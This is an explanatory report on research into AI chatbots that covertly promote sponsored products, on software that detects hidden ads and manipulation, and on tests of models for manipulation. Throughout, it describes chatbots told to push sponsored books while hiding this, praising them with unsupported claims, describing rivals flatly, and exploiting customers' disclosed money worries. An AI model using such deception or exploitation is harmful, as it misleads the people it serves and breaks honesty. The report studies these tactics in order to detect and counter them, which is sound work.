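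### Five versions of a bookshop

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro built an online shop with 5,495 popular Kindle books. In early 2026 they had each participant choose one book to receive. (They later had to pay people the price of the book instead, but neither side knew this during the experiment.)

The shop's software secretly chose a fifth of the displayed books at random to be sponsored, so on average they were no better or more relevant than the rest. Without any promotion, people should have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

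Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

- **Search:** an ordinary search page with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results.
- **Neutral chat:** a chatbot that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and the original catalog description under each.
- **Selling chat:** a chatbot that wrote its own descriptions, with instructions to push the sponsored book hard and never reveal that it was doing so.
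- **Labeled selling chat:** a chatbot with the same sales task, but with a warning to participants beforehand and a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book.
- **Subtle selling chat:** a chatbot with instructions to steer people without raising suspicion, for instance by keeping all the descriptions about the same length.

Every chatbot ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235B. The prompts for the two secretive versions told the model that participants had consented to being deceived, so the experiment can't show how readily these models would deceive customers who hadn't consented. However, a dishonest shop could make the same claim in its own prompt.

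| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Accuracy of those who noticed | Detection accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Selling chat | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labeled selling chat | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Subtle selling chat | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

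Replacing search with a chatbot had no clear effect by itself. Instructing the chatbot to sell raised the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points over the neutral chatbot. About one shopper in three therefore chose a sponsored book because of the sales pitch.

GPT-5.2 was the least effective model in the selling chat, at 47.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the most effective, at 67.9%. With only about 80 people per model, those differences could be due to chance.

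These shoppers were unusually easy to steer. They weren't spending their own money, and they were usually choosing among a handful of well-rated books. The researchers also asked them not to look up the books elsewhere, which is the obvious way to check a one-sided description. Someone buying a laptop would probably read a few reviews first, so we shouldn't expect 61% there.

### Why the detection scores are so low

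After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books the system seemed to favor, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Everyone else scored zero.

Of every 100 people who used the selling chat, about 22 said they noticed it promoting books. On average, 80% of the books they identified as promoted were sponsored. The other 78 people scored zero, so the overall average was only about 18%, mostly because people didn't notice the promotion.

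So few shoppers noticed because each sees only one conversation and never learns how the chatbot would have described the same book if another had been sponsored. Enthusiasm for one book in five also looks like a recommendation, which is what the shopper asked for.

The subtle version was even harder to notice. In that version, 14.6% of people reported bias, which was not significantly more than the roughly 11% in the search and neutral chat versions. Many of the people who reported bias in those two versions seem to have been guessing. But hiding the sales pitch also made it weaker. The rate at which people chose sponsored books was 14 points higher with the subtle chatbots than with the neutral chat, and 34 points higher with the chatbots that sold openly.

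The survey question is a weakness because it was about "bias" rather than selling. A participant could have recognized a sales pitch but considered it normal for a shop's assistant. This matters most for the labeled version, where Salvi and colleagues conclude from a score of 35.1% that nearly two in three people failed to identify the promoted books despite the labels. But 60% of that group said they had noticed no bias, so they were never asked which books the chatbot had promoted. Someone who remembered every label but didn't regard openly disclosed promotion as bias would have scored zero.

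A better survey would ask everyone which book the chatbot promoted most. It would also include shoppers whose chatbot had nothing to promote, to measure how often people suspect a sales pitch when there isn't one.

### What a "Sponsored" label changed

The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels than without them, but this difference could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a slight increase to a reduction of about 13 points. Even a 13-point reduction would leave most of the chatbot's influence intact. The comparison is also not fully randomized, because the researchers recruited the unlabeled group in January and the labeled group in February.

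Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. A label on a search result marks the whole advertisement. In a chat, it marks the book, and the shopper has to work out that the friendly explanation underneath is also part of the promotion. The chatbots sometimes used the label as a selling point by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

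Some shoppers may also have chosen a sponsored book because it suited them, even though they knew that someone had paid to promote it. Labels are meant to let people decide with that knowledge, so a high rate of sponsored choices doesn't by itself mean that the label failed.

A more detailed disclosure has worked better in politics. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Opinions moved 12.6 points when people received no disclosure, and about as much when they saw only a notice that the content was AI-generated. When people also saw a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, opinions moved 6.3 points. If disclosure had similarly halved the selling chat's effect, that effect would have dropped by about 17 points, which is more than the bookshop results allow.

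The card may have worked so well because the instructions it quoted included one to conceal the persuasive goal. People learned both that the chatbot was promoting one side and that it had been told to hide this. The chatbot in the labeled selling chat had no such instruction, so quoting its prompt would raise less suspicion. Shoppers would still learn that it had been told to make sponsored books "significantly more attractive", which is much more informative than the word "Sponsored". Nobody has tested this kind of disclosure with shoppers.

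### Praise for one book, silence about the rest

To find out how the chatbots sold books, Salvi and colleagues defined eleven sales techniques and had three language models check every book description for them. The researchers counted a technique only if all three models detected it, then compared how often each one appeared in descriptions of sponsored books and of competing books.

In the selling chat, the chatbots' most common technique was superlatives and emotional language, which appeared 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others. The chatbots also tied sponsored books to the shopper's stated tastes (65 points more often) and cited their popularity (33 points more often).

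False claims about details such as a book's rating or genre were rare, with a difference of 3 points. Praise not supported by the catalog, such as a claim that critics admired the book, was much more common, with a difference of 43 points. Some of that praise may be true, because these are well-known books whose reviews could have been in the models' training data. Shoppers can't tell which parts the chatbot made up.

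Sponsored descriptions were 67 words longer on average, sounded more confident, and scored 7 points lower on LIWC's Analytic scale for formal, logical writing. This differs from political persuasion, where AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because chatty sentences about what "you" would love lower the Analytic score even when they contain a good reason.

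The chatbots also treated the other books worse. They added caveats or warnings to rival books 55 points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave rivals flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Here are three invented descriptions for someone who wants a novel about the Second World War:

1. "A breathtaking story of courage, and ideal for you, since you love spy thrillers." (sponsored)
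2. "Good on naval history, but heavy going if you want a fast plot." (rival, with a caveat)
3. "A novel about two sisters in occupied France." (rival, described flatly)

The flat description is neither an emotional nor a rational appeal, because it doesn't argue for or against anything. It works only by contrast with the glowing description above it. The researchers call this pattern selective neglect.

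A chatbot can mislead by describing some options with less care than others, even when every sentence is true. A shopper who asks for advice will assume that each option got the same care, so a dull description suggests a dull book. If the chatbot could have said just as much in favor of the novel about the sisters, it has caused a false belief by omission, which is deception. The same omission would be harmless in an ordinary advertisement, since nobody expects a publisher to praise its competitors. Fact-checking wouldn't expose the problem, and software that looks for promotional wording would miss it because the problem is in the dull description.

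### Did neglecting the rivals cause the sales?

Caveats and flat descriptions were the strongest predictors of whether a chatbot sold the sponsored book. A chatbot that added caveats to every rival but never to the sponsored book was about 21 points more likely to sell it than one that treated all the books equally. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for appeals to the shopper's tastes. Superlatives and emotional language did not predict sales.

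These are associations, because each model chose its techniques as the conversation went along. Suppose someone asks for a novel about Antarctic exploration, and the shop finds one along with four books about something else. If the Antarctic novel is sponsored, the chatbot can truthfully warn that the other four don't fit, but the shopper would have chosen the novel anyway. If one of the other four is sponsored instead, the chatbot has little to criticize about the novel, and the shopper will probably ignore the sponsored book. Such caveats would then be more common when the sponsored book is chosen, even if they had no effect on the choice.

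Nearly every sponsored book received lavish praise, so there were hardly any conversations without it for comparison. Praise could therefore have been essential to the sale even though it didn't predict which conversations ended in one.

When Salvi and colleagues added the length and style of the descriptions to the same analysis, the results for caveats and flat descriptions narrowly missed statistical significance, partly because flat descriptions are also short, so flatness and length overlap.

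The chatbots in the subtle version sold much less than the selling chatbots. They gave rivals flat descriptions only 8 points more often than sponsored books, and they mentioned the shopper's tastes about half as much as the selling chatbots did. But their prompt changed several techniques at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of neglecting rivals. To do that, researchers could let a chatbot praise the sponsored book freely while requiring it to describe every rival fully and fairly. If sales barely fell, praise would account for most of the effect on sales.

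### Did people get a book they wanted?

Before revealing the sponsorship, the researchers offered each participant $1 in place of the book. In the three versions where the chatbot was selling, 38% to 39% kept their book, compared with 33% after a search and 30% after a neutral chat. The differences could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots had convinced participants, reasoning that people who had only given in to pressure would have taken the dollar.

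That is a reasonable argument that the participants weren't pressured, but not that they weren't deceived. Someone who has just read that a book is a breathtaking masterpiece will want to keep it whether or not the description is accurate. The participants also made this choice before they had read any of the book. Asking them a month later whether they had enjoyed it would be a much better test of whether the chatbot had served them well.

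The offer was also a crude measure of value. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar. The choice shows only whether a book was worth more than $1 to someone, so it wouldn't detect a drop in value from $6 to $3.

Shoppers in this study also lost little when the chatbot steered them to a sponsored book, because all the books came from lists of the best of recent decades and the sponsored one was usually a decent match for the request. A real sponsor might pay to promote a product that sells badly on its merits.

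The researchers then told participants which books had been sponsored and repeated the offer. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each selling version, 3.2 points in the neutral chat and an insignificant 1.2 points after a search. In the selling chat, most people who had kept their book still kept it, but 26 of roughly 150, or about one in six, gave it up. Five people switched the other way.

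The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels, even though they already knew about the sponsorship. The debriefing described the experiment as a study of AI manipulation, which may have put them off more than the labels had.

### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

Covert persuasion was far weaker in a field experiment on politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used the ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

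Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shift was 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation.

The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared in the real world. This is fairly convincing for politics, because most people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot and already have opinions that a passing remark won't change.

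Shopping is different in both respects. Someone who asks a chatbot for a book has raised the topic and wants a recommendation, so the sales pitch is certain to come up. They often have no opinion yet about the options, and a small push can lead them to choose one unfamiliar novel over another. The 1-point result is therefore weak evidence that covert selling would fail. It suggests that a chatbot would achieve little by slipping a brand into unrelated conversations, though nobody seems to have tested that over weeks with real purchases.

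The lack of visible cases is also less reassuring for shopping than for elections. If most shoppers don't notice that a chatbot is steering them, they won't report it. The seller would see the effect in its sales figures but has no reason to publish them.

### How advertising in chatbots works now

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. Salvi and colleagues note that companies had earlier described advertising in chat as a "last resort". By the end of August, the ads were earning $1 billion a year, at an annualized rate, from tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI's goal is $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030.

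OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have interacted with. Someone researching recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. Each ad is labeled and appears separately from the answer. At launch, OpenAI kept ads away from topics such as health and politics, and from accounts it believed belonged to minors. It also promised that ads would not influence answers and that advertisers would not see anyone's chats.

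OpenAI later described how this works. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system writes the reply while a separate one searches for matching ads, using a language model that reads the chat and suggests candidates. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, adds that the ad system interprets what the user wants over several turns and runs an auction. OpenAI promises that the ads, though based on the conversation, never influence it.

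If OpenAI keeps that promise, ChatGPT's ads resemble the neutral chat much more than the selling chat. In the bookshop, putting the sponsored book first without a sales pitch raised the share of shoppers who chose it to only about 7 percentage points above chance.

But the evidence for the separation comes from OpenAI itself, and the bookshop results suggest that users wouldn't notice if it failed. Outsiders could check by asking ChatGPT the same shopping questions many times before and after a company starts advertising. It would be a warning sign if the answers began to recommend the company more often, or to describe its rivals more briefly, while recommendations for similar companies that didn't advertise stayed the same. Salvi and colleagues propose independent audits of chatbots' instructions, and rules that require companies to separate recommendations from commercial goals.

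The separation also doesn't indicate how persuasive the ads themselves are. In October, OpenAI announced a visual ad format, which it will first test while ChatGPT is generating an image for the user. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the aim as helping people imagine how a product could fit into their lives, which is close to a definition of an aspirational appeal. OpenAI says it also checks whether a conversation is suitable for advertising, to keep ads away from emotionally vulnerable people.

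In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", a format that resembles the selling chat more closely. Clicking an ad starts a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. Users choose to enter the conversation and can see who sponsors it, so it isn't covert. But knowing about the sponsorship barely protected people in the labeled selling chat, and a business has little reason to have its agent describe competitors fairly.

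Some advertisers on Meta's platforms already use similar agents. Clicking an ad opens a separate window with a shopping assistant. EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future* reports that Smartly, which supplies the agents, credits this format with five times as many sales as Meta's basic ads. The figure is the vendor's own, and it doesn't separate sales gained through persuasion from sales gained by helping customers find what they were already looking for.

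## Can software detect AI-written promotion and manipulation?

Software can find most advertisements hidden in chatbot answers, as long as they resemble the ones it was trained on. It is less reliable at recognizing manipulation, and it can rarely determine from an advertisement's wording whether the claims are true.

### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

People use "AI detection" for four different tasks: finding out whether AI wrote a text, whether the text promotes something, whether it uses a particular persuasion technique, and whether it makes a false or unsupported claim. The answers can vary independently, as in these invented examples:

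| Text | AI wrote it | Promotes something | Appeals to emotion | Makes a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copywriter's "Plays 40 hours of video on one charge", for a phone that manages 20 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A chatbot's accurate summary of a phone manual | Yes | No | No | No |
| A charity worker's honest letter about a famine | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A chatbot's answer with the wrong date for a battle | Yes | No | No | Yes |

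Language models can make persuasion harder for software to detect by making it subtler. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* describes an experiment in which language models rewrote persuasive passages from news articles, diplomats' posts and Reddit debates. Some prompts asked for a plain paraphrase and others for subtler persuasion. Four models then judged whether each passage was persuasive. Their performance was measured with F1, which combines recall (the share of persuasive passages a detector finds) and precision (the share of flagged passages that are persuasive). Paraphrasing hardly changed the scores, but subtle rewriting lowered them by about 20% on average.

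Subtle rewriting made AI authorship easier to detect. Classifiers that measured 196 features of writing style could tell GPT-4.1 Mini's subtle rewrites from the human originals with up to 87% accuracy, compared with 76% for its paraphrases. The subtle versions used "might" and plain statements more often, which probably hid the persuasion but moved the text further from the original author's style.

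The two results aren't perfectly comparable, because the researchers trained the authorship classifiers on such rewrites but gave the persuasion judges no examples. The judges also did poorly even on the human originals from the Reddit debates, where the four models had F1 scores between 0.62 and 0.67. A judge that always answered "yes" would score 0.67, because half of the passages were persuasive.

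Detecting authorship is probably the least useful of the four tasks for catching deceptive promotion, because everything a chatbot writes is AI-written and honest companies also use AI to write their copy. Authorship detectors can also fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. The company Workado advertised its detector as 98% accurate, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in 2025 that independent testing had found only 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. According to the complaint, Workado's developers had tuned the underlying model only for academic writing.

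### Advertisements hidden in chatbot answers

Heineking and colleagues tested how well software detects generated native advertisements, which are promotions that a language model blends into an ordinary answer. They trained their detectors on the Webis Generated Native Ads 2025 dataset. To build it, researchers sent 9,062 mostly commercial queries to four AI search services, including Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity, and collected 30,731 answers. They then used language models to insert ads for real products, which produced another 13,996 answers. In *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2025*, Heineking, Zelch and colleagues (2025) describe a contest that used an earlier version of the dataset, with about 17,000 answers. Teams wrote hidden ads and tried to detect each other's.

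One answer in the 2025 dataset is a reply to a user who wanted a cheap cold brew coffee maker. It contains three ordinary suggestions, followed by a question about whether the user would also like cold brew on the go, and then praise for a tea company's bottle.

The researchers compared seven detectors of three kinds:

- Three sentence classifiers look at pairs of sentences and judge whether the second would follow the first in an answer without an ad.
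- Two token classifiers label each word, or piece of a word, as part of the product's name, the advertiser's name, the rest of the ad or ordinary text.
- Two lightweight programs need much less computing power. A random forest checks which words a sentence contains, and a support vector machine (SVM) averages numerical representations of their meanings.

The sentence and token classifiers are all transformers, the same type of neural network as the language models behind modern chatbots, but they are far smaller.

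To imitate advertisers trying to evade detection, the researchers regenerated the test set's 1,904 ads in each of the four styles introduced earlier: overt or covert, and emotional or rational. They kept the product, the user's query and the surrounding answer the same. Some of the new ads came from the models used for the training data or from close replacements, and others from newer models such as GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick. The table gives each detector's recall on the original test ads and on the newer models' ads.

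| Detector | Original ads | Overt, emotional | Overt, rational | Covert, emotional | Covert, rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (sentence) | 93.8% | 93.2% | 80.5% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| MPNet (sentence) | 92.6% | 94.9% | 80.9% | 74.3% | 59.2% |
| ModernBERT (sentence) | 97.7% | 99.2% | 94.2% | 90.2% | 80.8% |
| BERT (token) | 98.3% | 99.1% | 97.3% | 92.6% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT (token) | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
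| Random forest | 91.4% | 71.1% | 67.4% | 43.1% | 43.0% |
| SVM | 81.2% | 72.4% | 62.7% | 55.2% | 50.8% |

Covert-rational ads were the hardest for nearly every detector. Among the transformers, MPNet found the fewest (59.2%), followed by MiniLM (62.7%), while the ModernBERT token classifier found 98.9%. The random forest did well on familiar ads but missed more than half of the covert ones, which is a problem for ad blockers that have to run on a phone.

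Heineking and colleagues also compared the styles directly, using the same detector and group of ad-writing models. Overt ads were significantly easier to detect than covert ones in 26 of 28 comparisons, and emotional ads were significantly easier to detect than rational ones in 20 of 28. They suggest that a model needs extra vocabulary to create an emotional story, which gives a detector more to find. A rational appeal, such as a mention of battery life, looks much like the rest of an answer about phones.

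An ad blocker built this way would tend to remove emotional ads and let rational ones through, whether or not they were honest. But the researchers don't report asking people whether the ads read as emotional or covert. They took the differences in detection as a sign that their prompts had worked, which is partly circular.

### What an odds ratio of 0.165 means

Heineking and colleagues used an odds ratio to measure how a change in style affected detection. On the original test set, MiniLM found 1,785 ads and missed 119, so its odds of finding an ad were 15 to 1. On the newer models' covert-emotional ads, it found 1,355 and missed 549, so its odds fell to about 2.47 to 1.

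Odds ratio = (1,355 / 549) ÷ (1,785 / 119) ≈ 0.165

A ratio of 1 would mean the new style made no difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.20, so chance can't explain the drop.

MiniLM found about three-quarters as many ads, not a sixth as many, despite the odds ratio of 0.165. Odds change much faster than recall when a detector starts out finding nearly everything.

The researchers called a detector robust if the number of ads it found did not change significantly. Even the ModernBERT token classifier failed to meet this standard on the newer models' covert ads. It missed 22 of 1,904 covert-emotional ads, compared with 3 in the original test, but that increase would hardly matter to someone using an ad blocker.

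### Why most alarms could be false

Detectors look better in this test than they would in use, because 31% of the test answers contained an ad. MiniLM's precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 44 of the 4,316 ordinary answers, or about 1%. On the covert-rational ads from newer models, 96.5% of its alarms were correct.

Suppose that only 1 answer in 100 contains an ad, and that MiniLM checks 10,000 answers:

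- Of the 100 answers with an ad, it flags about 63.
- Of the 9,900 answers without one, it flags about 99.

Precision = 63 / (63 + 99) ≈ 39%

About three in five of MiniLM's flags would be wrong, so an ad blocker that deleted whatever it flagged would remove ordinary text more often than advertising. The ModernBERT token classifier wrongly flagged about 0.2% of ordinary answers, so about four in five of its flags would be correct under the same assumptions.

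### Advertising without a separate passage

In all of these tests, a model inserted the ad into a finished answer. This leaves a break between the ad and the surrounding text, which the sentence classifiers look for. A company could instead have a model write the whole answer with a bias, as the selling chatbots in the bookshop experiment partly did when they gave rival books flat descriptions. The answer would then have no such break, and a paid recommendation could have the same wording as an unpaid one.

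An ad blocker also has to identify where an ad begins and ends. The ModernBERT token classifier marked the exact product, advertiser and other ad text with an F1 of 0.80 on the original test and 0.69 on the newer models' covert-rational ads. In *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026*, part of the Touché series of research contests, teams now have to detect ads, locate them and rewrite the answer without them. The organizers use the 2025 dataset with an unpublished test portion in the same format, so a team could probably win without handling a new advertising style.

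Users may be able to prevent some hidden promotion instead of detecting it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request from the user made ten open models recommend sponsored products 47 times less often, and completely stopped two OpenAI models from recommending them. Asking for a table may work because it makes the model describe every option in the same terms, which leaves less room to praise one and neglect the others.

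### Recognizing persuasion techniques

Detectors do best with techniques that depend on individual words. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) trained a separate classifier for each of six propaganda techniques, and the one for loaded language had an F1 of 0.80.

*A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) reports an F1 score for loaded language of 0.68 in Polish, 0.60 in Bulgarian and 0.32 in Russian. For straw man arguments, which misrepresent an opponent's position, the score was 0.06 in Bulgarian and zero in the other two languages. A loaded word such as "shameful" appears in the sentence itself, but recognizing a straw man requires knowing what the opponent said. Straw men were also much rarer in the data, which could explain part of the gap.

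Fine distinctions between persuasion strategies are also difficult. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), three language models sorted 10,600 messages from charity fundraising conversations into 41 strategies. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.38 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect. They agreed better, at 0.66 to 0.75, on whether a message was an attempt to persuade. An expert who checked 100 of the labels accepted 84, but people tend to accept a plausible label once they have seen it. Nobody has measured how well people agree when they apply all 41 labels independently.

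Measured agreement between human annotators varies widely with the question. The annotators for *When Agents Persuade* agreed closely on whether an article was propaganda, with kappas of 0.81 and 0.85. The data used to train its technique classifiers came from a harder task, in which annotators had to mark the exact phrase and name the technique. Their agreement was at first only 0.24 to 0.28 on a similar scale, and rose to between 0.39 and 0.74 after discussion with a third annotator. A detector trained on such labels learns answers that annotators reached through discussion, and if it scores poorly, part of the reason may be that the question has no clear answer.

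Experts who labeled AI replies for Poungpeth and colleagues had a kappa (a measure of agreement) of 0.85 when every judgment was weighted equally, but only 0.60 when every technique was weighted equally, probably because they disagreed mostly about rare techniques. Book descriptions were much easier to label. Two people who coded 75 of them for *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* agreed perfectly on superlatives and emotional language, and nearly as well on appeals to popularity (0.85) and to the shopper's tastes (0.91). Language models agreed with one another less than the people did, especially on the more subjective techniques.

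### Recognizing manipulation

Whether a message is manipulative depends on its reader as well as its wording. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied company chatbots with a hidden instruction to steer customers towards one option. In one case, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The chatbot recommends the refund every time without the instruction, but when given it, the chatbot uses the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

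The researchers count a sales pitch as exploitative if it uses something the customer disclosed to persuade or pressure them to take the company's option, decide immediately or stop asking other people. This definition is narrower than most definitions of manipulation, which makes it easier to apply. Two people labeled 300 replies, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.90 on whether a reply pushed the company's option and 0.69 on whether it exploited the customer's situation. Two language models labeled the full dataset of 619,600 replies.

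Separating exploitative pitches from ordinary ones was the hardest task for software. Guessing would have been right half the time. The researchers report these average accuracies:

| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Statistics on words and word pairs in the reply | 64% |
| Best trained transformer, reply only | 79% |
| Best trained transformer, customer's message and reply | 83% |
| Best language model without special training | 62% |

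*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also reported weak results from a model not trained for the task. When the model looked for eight manipulative cues, it matched human raters only 57% of the time, though it agreed more with experts.

Whether a reply is exploitative can depend on the customer's message. For example, the invented line "You won't have to pay anything until spring" uses a poor customer's worries to sell an expensive plan, but it doesn't exploit a rich customer in this way. Jiang and colleagues tested this by replacing what customers had disclosed with the opposite. Among the 4,226 replies whose label changed, a detector given only the reply could do no better than chance, while one given both the message and the reply was right 96% of the time.

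The detectors would probably be less accurate in real use, because the researchers trained and tested them only on replies that both labeling models had judged the same way, which excluded many borderline cases. The detector also did worst with vulnerable customers, for whom detection matters most. With replies from open models, it missed 15% to 29% of exploitative pitches to these customers, compared with 8% to 16% for customers who had said the opposite, for instance that money was no issue. The researchers suggest that comfort and exploitation use many of the same words; either could begin with "I know money is tight."

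### Who told the chatbot to sell?

An auditor who finds an exploitative reply may also want to know whether the company asked for it, since a model sometimes pushes an option without being told to. Jiang and colleagues measured how often detectors ranked a company-directed pitch above one the model produced on its own, where guessing would score 50%. Detectors trained on openly stated goals scored about 95% on similar replies. When the company had told the chatbot to hide its goal, their scores fell to 61% for open models and 53% for closed ones. Two people who judged 50 such replies were right 56% and 66% of the time.

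The detectors scored 88% when the chatbot hid its goal by writing like a caring friend, but 48% when it gave only plain facts. Hidden ads were also harder to detect when their tone was factual.

Detectors could still recognize the exploitation when the company's goal was hidden. Training them on several styles raised the score for closed models' hidden goals from 53% to 84%, but this helps only if auditors can roughly anticipate how companies will hide their goals. The researchers suggest that platforms could instead require companies to register the commercial goals they give their chatbots, so that auditors wouldn't have to guess.

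### Checking whether a claim is true

To check a claim, software has to pick it out of the text, find relevant evidence and decide whether the evidence supports it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a model with web search did the last two steps for political claims. Advertising claims can be harder to check, because the advertiser often holds the best evidence. If a phone maker falsely advertises 40 hours of video, a search may find only the same figure on the maker's website and in online shops. Software that treated those pages as confirmation would wrongly accept the claim.

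Only a test of the product could expose Workado's claim that its AI detector was 98% accurate. The FTC's final order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. Software could compare claims with evidence that advertisers submit, but someone would still have to check that the tests were sound.

Roongta, Jose and colleagues (2025), in *Sheep's clothing, wolfish impact*, tested how well a model can judge an ad from the ad alone. They studied the ads that Adblock Plus, a popular ad blocker, allows by default under its "Acceptable Ads" program, which restricts the size and placement of ads but not their claims. In October 2024, the researchers collected ads with and without the blocker for four kinds of simulated user, and four annotators labeled each of 1,200 ads.

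| Simulated user | Problematic ads without the blocker | Problematic ads with the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| United States, not logged in | 23% | 40% |
| Germany, not logged in | 34% | 39% (not significant) |
| United States, over 18 | 35% | 44% |
| United States, under 18 | 26% | 47% |

On average, the share of problematic ads was 13.6 percentage points higher with the blocker. Its users saw fewer ads per page, so they didn't necessarily see more problematic ads in total. "Problematic" also covers much more than deception, including political ads, fake buttons, automatic video and gambling ads shown to minors. The researchers did not record whether AI had written any of the ads.

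The annotators agreed well overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement on deceptive claims was 0.75. With a list of keywords for each category, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the human labels was 0.74 overall and 0.65 on deceptive claims. Its overall agreement fell to 0.39 without the keywords.

The model mistakenly flagged an American Express savings product as deceptive, for example, because the advertisement offered 4.5% interest. A person would have recognized that as a normal rate at the time, and the researchers suggest giving the model web search so it could check. They left fraud and scams out of the automated test because recognizing those requires knowing an advertiser's past behavior and connections.

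## How are language models tested for manipulation?

Researchers test three things: whether a model can change people's beliefs or behavior, whether it uses manipulative tactics without being told to, and whether it will write manipulative or deceptive text on request. Current models can change people's beliefs. They manipulate much less often on their own than when told to, and they refuse most openly harmful requests. But the tests mainly measure the use of fear, guilt and pressure, so a model that persuades with false or selective facts can pass them.

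A chatbot can do well on one test of manipulation and badly on another. A phone maker's assistant might refuse to write a fake customer review but, once it has a sales target, make parents feel guilty about owning an old phone. Finding out whether those parents then buy a new one would take a separate test.

### Can a model change what people believe and do?

For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two invented dietary supplements. The test had four steps:

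1. Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. About two-thirds chatted with Gemini, which had a secret goal such as promoting the risky fund. For half of them, its prompt told it to use specific manipulative tactics. For the other half, the prompt told it not to deceive them or invent misinformation. The remaining third read cards that favored one side.
3. Participants rated their view again.
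4. They could then act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

The table shows how many of the people who started on the other side switched to the side that Gemini or the cards promoted.

| Topic | Read cards | Gemini with a goal only | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

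On policy and finance, Gemini converted far more people than the cards did. Telling it to manipulate added only about three points, which could be due to chance.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that the AI was least effective on health. This is true relative to the cards, which were unusually persuasive on health, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. But the manipulative instructions also made more difference to how many people switched on health than on any other topic. When Gemini did not have these instructions, participants found it repetitive and not very helpful, possibly because its safety training made it cautious about medical topics.

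Actions changed less than opinions. In the finance test, 52% of people who read the cards staked some of a bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 60% to 62% of those who talked to Gemini. Donations to a political group rose from 12% to 15%, which could be chance, and Gemini had no detectable effect on whether people paid for a supplement. Signatures on petitions for Gemini's side rose from 34% to about 40%, but the researchers offered people only the petition that matched their final view, so part of that increase follows from people changing their minds.

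These results don't separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion. A good argument could have changed someone's mind as easily as a guilt trip, so the researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy". The cards were also one-sided, so comparing Gemini with them shows what a conversation adds to selective information, but not how much the selective information misled people.

Results from one country may not apply to another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

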